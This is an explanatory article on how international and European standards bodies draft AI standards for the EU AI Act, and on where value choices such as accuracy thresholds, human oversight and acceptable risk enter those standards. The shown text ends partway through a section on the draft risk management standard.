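# How technical standards bodies make value choices about AI

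## The standards bodies and how an AI standard is made

A technical standard is a set of rules or guidance that a recognised standards body has agreed on and published. Following one is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Standards fix the dimensions of shipping containers and bank cards, and since the late 2010s standards bodies have also written them for artificial intelligence (AI). Some AI standards cover vocabulary, test methods or log formats. Others cover how a company should decide whether a system's remaining risk is acceptable, which bias to treat as unwanted, or what a human overseer must be able to do. These decisions affect job applicants, patients and many others who will never read a standard, so it matters who makes them and how.

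### Four organisations and two committees

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) publish standards for worldwide use. Both are private associations under Swiss law, based in Geneva, not treaty organizations whose members are states. ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country, such as DIN in Germany, AFNOR in France and BSI in the United Kingdom. Some of these bodies are private associations, such as DIN, and others are state agencies, such as Luxembourg's ILNAS. IEC's members are national committees for electrical and electronic technology.

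CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts. CENELEC covers electrotechnical subjects, and CEN covers most others. Both are non-profit associations under Belgian law, and each has members from 34 countries: the 27 EU states plus Iceland, North Macedonia, Norway, Serbia, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. They are private, but they have a public role in EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, names CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI as the recognised European standardisation organisations. When the Commission wants standards to support a law, it sends one or more of them a formal standardisation request. A European standard written in response to such a request is called a harmonised standard.

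ISO and IEC develop AI standards through subcommittee 42 (SC 42) of JTC 1, their joint technical committee for information technology. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. By July 2026 SC 42 had published 44 documents and was developing 48, while JTC 21 had published 18 and was developing 35, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet on a Luxembourg government site. SC 42 leads JTC 1's programme on AI and advises other committees. JTC 21's written brief requires it to serve European market and societal needs and to "underpin primarily EU legislation, policies, principles, and values".

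The Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN and the Frankfurt Agreement between IEC and CENELEC connect international and European standards work. The European bodies can adopt a finished international text unchanged, or both sides can develop one text in parallel, with one side leading and a vote at each level. JTC 21 has used both routes. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) distributes for a JTC 21 task group, describes an enquiry on adopting ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, directly in Europe. It also describes a parallel project on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, led by ISO and IEC.

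JTC 21 sometimes prefers to write its own text. In September 2024, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that the committee had declined to develop two key standards for the EU's AI law jointly with ISO and IEC. The European Commission favours international standards where they fit the law. But it asked for a new European standard on quality management systems because it found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on a neighbouring subject, do not match what EU law requires.

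### The EU AI Act in outline

The EU published the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in July 2024. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, places detailed duties on high-risk systems, requires disclosure for a further group such as chatbots, and leaves the rest alone. General-purpose models, which include large language models, have a separate chapter. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, or if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring and law enforcement. Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires the provider to run a quality management system. The provider is the person or organisation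 that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Missing standards were one reason for the delay, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains in an October 2026 update.

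Articles 9 to 15 are worded generally. Article 15, for instance, requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure. In EU product law, general obligations of this kind are called essential requirements, and standards supply the detail. The European Commission treats Articles 9 to 15 this way in its standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC. The first version of the request, from May 2023, set a deadline of April 2025, which the two bodies missed. A new request followed in mid-2025. Its deadline was August 2026, according to the JTC 21 secretariat's slides for member states (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). JTC 21 had one of the requested standards ready by then.

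### One draft from proposal to publication

That standard is EN 18286, which covers the quality management system for Article 17. A European project normally starts with a proposal for a new work item, which the committee has to accept. The Commission's request prompted this one, and JTC 21 gave the work to its working group on operational aspects.

Individual experts write the draft. They apply through their national standards body, but in the working group they contribute in a personal capacity and do not cast their country's vote. An editor maintains the draft, circulates revised versions and proposes an answer to each comment. An expert who disagrees with an answer can ask the group to reconsider it. The group looks for consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues and does not require unanimity. European Commission officials attend the meetings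 as counsellors and observers but do not draft, and the Commission sees drafts for the AI Act before they go out for enquiry.

The next stage is the public enquiry, in which the text, now labelled prEN, goes to all the national standards bodies for twelve weeks of voting and comment. For prEN 18286 the period ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, and 17 liaison or partner organisations were entitled to comment, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone in a member country may send comments through their national body without belonging to it, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), and CEN found that 31 national bodies run an online platform for these comments. A national committee then sorts the comments it has received, agrees a national position and decides the vote. Luxembourg's AI committee, a small one, has 28 delegates.

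National consultations on the same draft can run at different times. BSI opened the human oversight draft for comment in Britain on 30 July 2026 (*BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026), and DIN (2026) took comments on it in Germany until 7 October.

When an enquiry closes, the vote on a draft must pass two tests, one based on the number of national bodies in favour and the other on the populations of their countries. The draft of EN 18286 failed both and drew 1,288 comments. It then went back to the experts for the next stage, comment resolution. The editor proposed a resolution for every comment, and ETUC reported a five-day meeting in London in early March 2026 on the comments still in dispute.

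The national bodies then voted a second time, on the revised text. In this formal vote, they accept or reject the whole document and can no longer make technical changes. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains the October 2025 decision to let AI drafts skip this vote after a successful enquiry, but prEN 18286's enquiry had not succeeded. The vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and this time the text passed. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July.

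After CEN and CENELEC publish a European standard, their rules require members to give it the status of a national standard, so EN 18286 becomes DIN EN 18286 in Germany. The Commission also checks a harmonised standard against the law. If satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, a step known as citation. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the citation of EN 18286 to 14 October 2026, a little under a year after the enquiry opened.

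The experts choose the wording, but only the national bodies vote on it. During the enquiry, national bodies can object to particular passages. By the formal vote, a national body that still dislikes one clause can only accept it or vote against the entire document.

SC 42 follows a similar path but uses different names for the stages. A new proposal (NP) leads to a working draft, then a committee draft (CD), a draft international standard (DIS) and a final draft (FDIS), and national bodies comment or vote along the way.

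### Document types and the verbs inside them

These committees also publish documents that are not full standards. A technical report (TR) only provides information. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* says that one such report, which explains how the AI Act standards fit together, contains neither requirements nor guidance. A technical specification (TS) may contain requirements, but it needs less agreement than a full standard and suits subjects where practice is still changing. SC 42 chose this form in 2024 for ISO/IEC TS 12791, on treating unwanted bias in classification and regression, two common machine learning tasks.

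Full standards also differ in what they regulate. A management system standard covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities, records and internal reviews. ISO/IEC 42001 is of this type, and a company can conform to it without showing that any particular AI system performs well. A requirement standard sets conditions that an assessor can check, often on the system itself. These categories overlap. EN 18286, for example, sets requirements for a management system. A guidance standard, by contrast, gives advice and sets no conditions for an assessor to check. SC 42's text on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, is guidance, while JTC 21 is writing requirements on the same subject.

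Within a document, the verb shows how binding each sentence is. "Shall" marks a requirement, which anyone claiming to conform to the standard must meet. "Should" marks a recommendation, which a provider can decline and still conform. "May" gives permission, and "can" states only that something is possible. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows a clause on these verbal forms near the front of the human oversight draft.

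If a standard said "The provider shall consult the people affected", everyone claiming conformity would have to do so. With "should", the sentence would be advice, and with "can", it would neither require nor recommend consultation. Drafters can therefore make a safeguard optional by changing one word. Even "shall" binds only those who choose to follow the standard, unless a law or contract requires them to follow it.

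### The standards for the AI Act and their present stage

The Commission's request covers ten areas. They closely follow Articles 9 to 15 and 17 and add conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the rules. On 21 October 2026, the European Parliament counted one finished harmonised standard, EN 18286, with the rest still in development.

Several drafts went to enquiry in the spring and summer of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* gave the end of July as the closing date for the risk management enquiry, although DIN (2026) accepted German comments until 11 November. The cybersecurity draft was open for comment in Lithuania from 15 May to 14 July (CEN, *prEN 18282*, 2026). *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international text on logging had become a final draft and the European text had reached enquiry.

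| Document | Subject and article of the AI Act | Latest recorded stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system (17) | Published July 2026, cited 14 October 2026 | Digital Policy Alert |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management (9) | Enquiry; German comments closed 11 November 2026 | DIN |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias (10) | Working draft, March 2026 | CEN-CENELEC |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets (10) | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
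| prEN 18229-1 | Logging (12) | Enquiry, spring 2026 | Smith |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging, international text (12, in part) | Final draft, June 2026 | Smith |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency (13) | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight (14) | Enquiry; German comments closed 7 October 2026 | DIN |
| Draft on accuracy and robustness | Accuracy and robustness (15) | Due for Commission review before enquiry, February 2026 | ETUC |
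| prEN 18281 | Evaluating computer vision (15) | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| prEN ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluating language processing (15) | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity (15) | Enquiry, May to July 2026 | CEN |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment framework (43) | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |

The same number can refer to different drafts at different times, which can mislead anyone who compares older documents. In February 2026, prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and prEN 18229-2 covered accuracy and robustness. By July, JTC 21 had split the first draft into three parts, and 18229-2 was the number for transparency.

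The planned dates leave some room before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, but not much. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists 30 March 2027 for publication of the risk management standard, and its *prEN 18229-1* lists 30 May 2027 for the European text on logging. EN 18286 was cited about three months after its adoption. At the same pace, these two standards would have legal effect by late summer 2027. A failed enquiry like the one in January 2026 would take up much of the remaining time. The bias standard is further behind. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* dates the start of that project to August 2024, and its drafters were still consulting on a working draft in spring 2026.

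This programme does not cover general-purpose models. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them, and it points their providers to a voluntary code of practice instead.

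## What separates a value choice from a technical requirement

A value choice is a decision between options that the facts and the agreed purpose leave open, and that favours some people's interests or some goods over others. The drafters have nothing to choose if measurement or the agreed purpose already determines the option. If several options remain but nobody gains or loses by the selection, they could pick one at random.

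Few clauses in an AI standard are purely value choices. A single sentence can combine a measurement method, an agreed format, an interpretation of the law and a judgement about whose losses matter more. It is therefore easier to classify the individual questions within a clause than the clause as a whole.

### Conventions, measurements and points of law

The size of an electrical plug is a coordination convention. Pins that are too thin overheat, but many other sizes are possible, and almost any of them works if everyone in a country uses the same one. A manufacturer whose plug becomes the national standard benefits by avoiding retooling, but the choice hardly matters to households. A rule that sockets must have shutters to keep out a child's hairpin, however, involves a value choice. Shutters make every socket slightly more expensive and save some children from electric shocks, and no fact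 about electricity determines how much that protection is worth.

An error rate can be measured empirically. A tester can compare a skin cancer detector's results on 10,000 photographs with the correct diagnoses and count the melanomas it missed. A patient group and a manufacturer that use the same method on the same photographs should get the same number, even if their interests differ. They may still disagree about which patients the photographs should show and how low the error rate must be.

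A value choice arises when several answers would all satisfy the law, whereas legal interpretation concerns what a legislature has already decided. For example, Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system, and lawyers must interpret whether a reviewer who sees every output but cannot change any would be enough. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads the article as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not merely be present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) reaches a similar view by comparing Article 14 with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The wording of Article 22 seems to call for a human somewhere in the decision process, a role that a clerk who rubber-stamps every output could formally fill. Lawyers' values may influence how they read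 such articles, but they are arguing about what the law requires, and a court can settle that question.

According to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025), ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC guidelines prohibit standards committees from handling legal compliance, to avoid creating barriers to trade. But a committee that writes a standard to support a statute can hardly avoid interpreting the statute. For example, the draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, has a note on what traceability means "in the context of Article 12".

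In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) point out that judges often interpret rights after the event and for one case, whereas risk regulators need general criteria in advance. The people involved may also disagree about which values, priorities and assumptions are legitimate, which Orwat and colleagues call normative ambiguity. They say this ambiguity leads to critical choices, including how to use metrics, how to balance conflicting values and how much risk to accept.

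### Inductive risk and the decision threshold

Values enter even into metrics and error rates, which look like the most technical part of a standard. The philosopher Richard Rudner explained why in a 1953 paper, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never makes an empirical hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, a careful person would demand much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

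Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that whoever reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Heather Douglas added in 2000 that researchers face inductive risk well before they reach a conclusion. In studies of rats exposed to dioxin, pathologists had to classify ambiguous liver slides as cancerous or not. Pathologists who tend to call doubtful slides cancerous make dioxin look more dangerous than those who tend not to. Douglas also argued that values may help to decide how much evidence is enough but are not evidence themselves, so a wish that dioxin were harmless is no reason to believe that it is.

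Jeffrey's reply would suit a standard that only required providers to publish error rates. But the AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy before a provider may sell it, so somebody has to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

A small calculation shows where values enter. It uses melanoma detection, the running example in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a detector gives each mole a probability p of being a melanoma. A false positive, which sends a healthy patient for further tests, has a penalty of C_FP. A false negative, which misses a melanoma, has a penalty of C_FN. Correct answers have no penalty.

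If the system flags the mole, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does not flag the mole, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper option when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN.

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN). The system should therefore flag every mole whose probability lies above the threshold

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

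If the two errors are equally bad, t is 0.5. If a missed melanoma is four times as bad as a false alarm, t is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2.

If 1,000 moles each have a 0.3 probability of being melanoma, about 300 of them are melanomas. A system with a threshold of 0.5 flags none and misses all 300, while a system with a threshold of 0.2 flags all 1,000 and raises 700 false alarms. If a missed melanoma and a false alarm are judged equally harmful, the 0.5 threshold is better because it makes 300 errors instead of 700. If a missed melanoma is judged four times as harmful, the 300 misses count as 1,200 false alarms, so the 0.2 threshold is better. Both calculations use the same photographs, model and probabilities, and differ only in the judgement about harm.

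The formula needs probabilities that match real frequencies and a common scale for the two harms. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that any factor weighting one error against the other assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which some ethicists reject. But even a developer who rejects the common scale has to choose a probability t at which the software flags moles, and that choice implies a ratio between the harms: C_FN / C_FP = (1 − t) / t. A developer who sets t at 0.1 acts as if a missed melanoma were nine times as bad as a false alarm, even if no one has said so.

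### Veale's list and the final AI Act

*Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act*, by Michael Veale of University College London, lists value-laden decisions that five articles of the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act would have left to a standards body. The legislature changed all five articles before adopting the Act in 2024.

| Article | A question Veale raised about the proposal | Wording of the Act as adopted | Still open |
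|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Which risks count, and risks to whom? | Names risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Which harms to look for, and whether to consult the people affected |
| 10, data | Which kind of bias should a provider examine? | Limits the examination to bias that may affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination | How to measure it |
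| 12, logging | How much data should the logs collect? | Drops a sentence that tied logging to recognised standards; keeps "appropriate" traceability | What level is appropriate |
| 14, human oversight | How unsure must a system be before it warns its overseer? | Replaces "fully understand" with "properly understand" the system | Any confidence level for a warning |
| 15, accuracy | Is any level of performance too low? | Keeps "appropriate"; adds that the Commission shall encourage benchmarks | Any minimum figure |

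Most of Veale's questions still apply, although Articles 9 and 10 are now narrower. Article 14 is now more flexible because its list of what overseers must be able to do applies "as appropriate and proportionate" (quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026). The legislature kept the word "accuracy" in the final text, which Veale had expected it to drop because the word is also the name of a particular metric. The Commission's standardisation request now explains that "accuracy" means how well a system performs its task, not statistical accuracy.

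The questions about Articles 12, 14 and 15 are good tests because JTC 21 is writing a part of the prEN 18229 series on each subject.

### A log format, an accuracy level and human oversight

A log format seems to be a matter of compatibility, like the shape of a plug. It does not matter whether the date comes before or after the event code, as long as every program that reads the log expects the same order. Whether a given log allows an engineer to reconstruct a failure is an empirical question that a trial can answer.

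The May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, available in part from iTeh Standards, is mostly about which events to record and how long to keep the records. It requires the provider to determine the level of traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose. The provider must also answer a set of questions about the dangers it has identified, starting with whether any harm would be irreversible. If so, it must keep the logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. This rule may well be a good one, but it is a value choice because no measurement could have produced it. Long retention helps an injured person who discovers the harm years later, but it costs money and keeps other people's data on file for longer. Veale feared that the article on logging could become a legal basis for collecting data on a huge scale. The drafters have put the injured person first where harm is irreversible,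 and they cover privacy in a separate clause.

Requiring an "appropriate" level of accuracy leaves far more to decide. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide the decision into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what score to accept. If 2 moles in 1,000 are melanomas, a program that always answers "benign" is right 99.8% of the time, but its recall, the share of melanomas it finds, is zero. Precision, the share of flagged moles that are melanomas, does not count missed cases. Developers can combine recall and precision into a single F-score, but it is hard to tell from the score alone how much weight each received.

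The test data matter too. A test set can match the population by sex and, separately, by ethnicity, and still give an unreliable picture of how the system performs for Black women. Setting the acceptance level also means deciding whether a detector should match the average dermatologist or the best one. If a hospital uses it to replace specialist check-ups for high-risk patients, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues would require it to outperform dermatologists. If it only supports general practitioners who see the wider population, a lower level may be enough.

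A court could find that a detector that misses most melanomas breaches Article 15, whatever its maker's reasons. But within the range a court would accept, raising or lowering the detection threshold moves harm from one group of patients to another.

The European standard is unlikely to set a figure for accuracy. JTC 21 has moved accuracy into a separate Part 4, a project that DIN dates to 4 August 2026. StandICT.eu says its scope covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for accuracy and is "not specific to any particular sector". The other parts have nearly identical scopes. This general approach follows official policy. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) cites advice from the Commission's Joint Research Centre that the standards should consist of a few requirements for all sectors, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary. Veale thought it ridiculous to have one standard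 for a system that helps judges and a system that monitors a telecoms network, but he also saw that more specific standards would contain more value choices.

"Effective" human oversight raises all the kinds of question at once. The law requires that the overseer be able to override the system. Whether overseers catch errors is an empirical question, and often they do not, because people tend to trust a machine's output too readily, which is known as automation bias. The contents list of prEN 18229-3 published by DIN includes a clause on testing for automation bias.

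The same list divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Under retrospective review, a job applicant whom the system wrongly rejects may get a correction after the job has gone to someone else. Continuous monitoring might prevent the rejection, but it requires more staff time from the employer. The draft also has clauses on reaction time, overloaded overseers, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically impossible. For each, someone has to decide how much speed or money to give up for more human control.

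Ho-Dac and Martinez (2024), in *Contrôle humain de l'Intelligence Artificielle et normalisation technique*, argue that this decision belongs to the legislature. In their view, the degree of oversight is a political compromise between efficient technology and human autonomy, and a society may insist on a human decision even where a machine would do better. They rely on EU case law that reserves essential rules involving political choices to the legislature. A standard could then specify how to carry out the oversight and could strengthen it, but not reduce it. However, the Act does not define human oversight, which they regret, so even drafters who want to stay within their role have to decide what the legislature left vague.

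A related problem will arise in Part 2 of the series, on transparency, whose draft edition DIN plans for January 2027. Veale asked which explanation a system should show when two are equally plausible, and whether 80% confidence should trigger a red warning. A low bar for warnings produces so many that overseers learn to ignore them, while a high bar exposes people to errors without notice. The threshold formula also applies here.

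### How a value choice goes unacknowledged

A value choice is unacknowledged when drafters make it, or leave it to someone else, without telling the reader that it is a choice between competing interests. The omission may be unintentional, since engineers who have used the same default for twenty years may not notice that it favours anybody.

Standards can make value choices in their definitions, where few readers look for policy. In prEN 18229-1, "harm" means injury to health or interference with fundamental rights. A note adds that damage to property or the environment counts only when it can lead to one of these. A provider who follows the definition can therefore leave a polluted river out of the analysis if the pollution threatens nobody's health or rights. This limit has a basis in Article 9 of the Act, which also refers to health, safety and fundamental rights. Another note to the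 definition favors the people affected, because it counts interference with a right even if they are unaware of it.

A default setting can involve a value choice. Much classification software flags a case at a probability of 0.5 unless the developer changes the threshold, which treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. A standard that recommends plain accuracy without comment has the same effect, because accuracy gives both errors the same weight.

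A value choice made by leaving something out is harder to spot, because there is no sentence to object to. Veale asked whether a standard's method for identifying risks would include talking to the people affected. If the standard has no clause on consultation, a provider can conform without speaking to any of them. He also distinguished harms such as a refused loan from harms of representation, such as search results that stereotype a group or software that cannot handle a dialect. If drafters list only the first kind, a provider following the list may never look for the second.

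Finally, drafters can pass the choice to the provider. Ho-Dac and Martinez grade a rule by its verb and also ask whether it is strict, meaning that it applies directly, or variable, meaning that the person bound by it has to fill in its content. "The provider shall keep logs for five years" would be a strict rule. The draft's requirement to determine the appropriate level of traceability also uses "shall" but is variable. The provider has even more freedom than this suggests, because "intended purpose" in the draft, as in the Act, means the use that the provider intends.

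ISO and IEC documents take a similar approach to values, according to a review in *Governing Through Standards* (Gonzalez Torres and Ali-Vehmas, 2024). ISO/IEC TR 24368, a technical report on ethical concerns, favours no particular set of values and lists questions for organisations to consider. Another technical report, on trustworthiness, refers to the values of each system's stakeholders. ISO/IEC 38507, on governance, makes an organisation's top management responsible for values. Gonzalez Torres and Ali-Vehmas see merit in flexibility because the same standard has to work in countries with different values. They propose a minimum set of agreed values, which would be put in writing and which each region could build on.

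The fullest study of this pattern in European AI standards is Gornet's (2025) doctoral thesis at Télécom Paris, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*. It combines a quantitative analysis of 436 AI ethics charters, a study of the AI Act and the standards system, and interviews with experts from JTC 21. In the charters, some ethical principles had spread everywhere while others remained specific to certain kinds of organisation. Gornet concluded from the legal study that many normative choices are left to the technical standards, at the end of the process, and that even definitions of seemingly technical terms reflect values. In the interviews, Gornet found that the Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused many technical specialists, who were also under pressure to deliver on time.

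The main finding of Gornet's thesis is that standards contain value choices, yet standards bodies avoid the hard ones by keeping their documents general. Both can be true if leaving a choice to the provider counts as a way of making it. Gornet argues that, because of this generality, the standards repeat the content of the ethics charters and are not precise enough to turn principles into practice. Gornet's remedy is to write standards for particular uses, where drafters could set specific requirements.

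Interviews are better evidence of how drafters experience their work than of what the finished clauses contain. Gornet last updated the thesis in March 2025, before any of the drafts discussed here went to enquiry. The 2026 texts only partly support the prediction. The logging draft goes beyond the Act by linking specific dangers to specific duties, such as longer retention. But it lets the provider decide the appropriate level of traceability, much as Gornet expected.

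### Is every requirement a value choice?

A sceptic can use Rudner's argument to reject the distinction between value choices and technical requirements. If accepting any hypothesis involves judging how serious an error would be, then an engineer who trusts a voltmeter has also made a value judgement. Every line of every standard would then be value-laden, so calling one line a value choice would not distinguish it from the rest.

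Rudner's examples of the buckles and the drug suggest an answer. Both involve inductive risk, but a wrong decision about the drug can kill people, and the people harmed may not be those who made the decision. The definition used here is also narrower than "involves values". Nobody gains or loses by the order of fields in a log, and counting settles an error rate, so neither is a value choice. One practical check is whether well-informed people who agree on the facts and the purpose would still disagree because they could suffer different losses. Patients, hospitals and insurers might well disagree in this way about a melanoma threshold, but they would not about a date format.

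The boundary between a value choice and a technical requirement is gradual, and depends largely on how specifically people have agreed on the system's purpose. "Detecting melanoma" leaves the detection threshold open, while "finding at least 95% of melanomas, whatever the number of false alarms" nearly fixes it. A more detailed purpose moves the value choice to whoever wrote the purpose, which under the AI Act is usually the provider.

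### Do process standards choose nothing?

A process standard prescribes steps to follow and records to keep, but not an outcome to reach. Its drafters can say they have taken no position on how many missed melanomas are tolerable, because the standard requires the provider to choose an acceptable level, justify it and document it.

Veale replies that leaving the decision to providers is itself a value choice, because a provider who follows a cited standard enjoys a presumption of conformity. Suppose two companies follow the same steps, but one accepts a detector that misses 5% of melanomas and the other accepts one that misses 20%. If the standard sets no limit and both have kept the required records, both can claim the presumption. The drafters have then decided that either result satisfies the standard, and that the companies, not patients or a public authority, will initially choose between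 them. The choice of steps also matters, since a duty to consult patients, for example, brings in people whom a duty to consult only engineers would leave out. The risk acceptability criteria that a provider sets for itself, which the next section covers, work in the same way.

A process standard can still be a suitable instrument. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that accuracy involves many normative decisions, but they also conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work across such different uses. They want providers to document the judgements behind their metrics as well as the scores. In 2024, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt likewise argued for ethical disclosure by default. A process standard could require a melanoma detector's maker to record its threshold of 0.2. It could also require the maker to record that this threshold treats one missed cancer as equal to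 four false alarms, who agreed to that ratio, and why. The standard would not set an outcome in either case, but with the fuller record a patient group or an inspector would know exactly what to dispute.

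## Acceptable risk

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce its risks until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The phrase does not specify who judges or by what measure. JTC 21 is working out the detail in prEN 18228, its draft standard on risk management. The draft is a process standard, and it leaves the hardest value choice, how much risk is acceptable, to the provider.

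### From hazard to acceptable risk

The May 2026 draft, available in part from iTeh Standards, defines acceptable risk through a series of simpler terms. The table applies them to a tool that screens job applications.

| Term | Meaning in the draft | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The tool marks down foreign diplomas because few past hires had one |
| Hazardous situation | Circumstances that expose people to a hazard | An employer uses the tool on applicants who studied abroad |
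| Harm | Injury to health, or interference with fundamental rights | A qualified applicant loses an interview through discrimination |
| Severity | A measure of the possible consequences, not necessarily a number | What the lost interview costs the applicant |
| Risk | The probability of harm combined with its severity | How often such rejections happen, and how bad they are |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after safeguards | Wrongful rejections that continue after retraining and human review |
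| Acceptable risk | The level that people accept in a given context, given society's current values | The rate of wrongful rejection that society would tolerate |

The definition of harm matters most, because an effect that does not count as harm cannot create a risk. Most of these definitions come from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is guidance for committees that write safety standards. Under the guide, damage to property or the environment is harm in itself, but the draft includes such damage only where it can lead to injury or interference with rights. The logging draft has the same limit.

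JTC 21 made this change fairly late. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), the October draft of prEN 18286, reproduces an earlier definition from prEN 18228 that still included property and the environment.

The draft's view of rights is much broader. It defines interference as an impairment of the protection that a right provides, whether or not any loss follows. For example, reading another person's data without consent interferes with their privacy even if nothing else happens.

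The definition of acceptable risk refers to "the current values of society", but society takes no part in the procedure. According to the draft's introduction, the provider evaluates whether the residual risks are acceptable.

### Risk to people and risk to an organisation

ISO 31000, ISO's general guideline on risk management, defines risk differently, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The objectives are those of the organisation that manages the risk. The effect can be good or bad, so both a lawsuit and an unexpectedly large order count as risks.

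Suppose the hiring tool wrongly rejects 300 people. The risk to the vendor's objectives may be small, because rejected applicants seldom learn the reason and few sue. If risk instead means the probability and severity of harm to people, all 300 rejections count, whether or not anyone complains.

The organisational concept is useful because a company's board has to compare very different threats when it decides where to spend money, and effects on the company's objectives give it a common measure. ISO/IEC 23894 applies this approach to AI. ELOT's *Information technology*, a Greek catalogue entry, describes it as guidance on managing AI-related risks for organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI. A company can also make protecting applicants one of its objectives, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires an assessment of how an AI system may affect individuals and society. The two concepts can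 therefore lead to similar safeguards, but under the organisational concept, the company decides how much the applicants' losses matter compared with its other aims.

This difference helped to rule out ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. According to Smith, the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises the Act, indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act. The Commission gave its reasons in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* dates the reply to 12 February 2026. The Commission had found "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in their concepts of risk and the aims of their management systems, and concluded that the standard was unsuitable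 for meeting the requirements and objectives of Article 17.

The Commission was interpreting the law. Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, so the legislature had already chosen between the concepts. The finding does not make ISO/IEC 42001 a poor standard for a company that wants to organize its own AI governance.

JTC 21's own texts distinguish the risks an organisation faces from the risks of an AI system. The October 2025 draft of prEN 18286 has a clause on risks to the functioning of the quality management system, with a note warning readers not to confuse them with the risks of the AI system. prEN 18228 excludes the risks that organisations face from its scope and deals with ISO 31000 in a short annex.

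### The draft step by step

The procedure in prEN 18228 begins with the provider's top management, whose responsibilities include a policy for establishing risk acceptability criteria, the rules for judging whether a remaining risk is tolerable. The provider then sets criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk, because risks that are each tolerable may be too much together. A risk management plan and a file of records complete the preparation.

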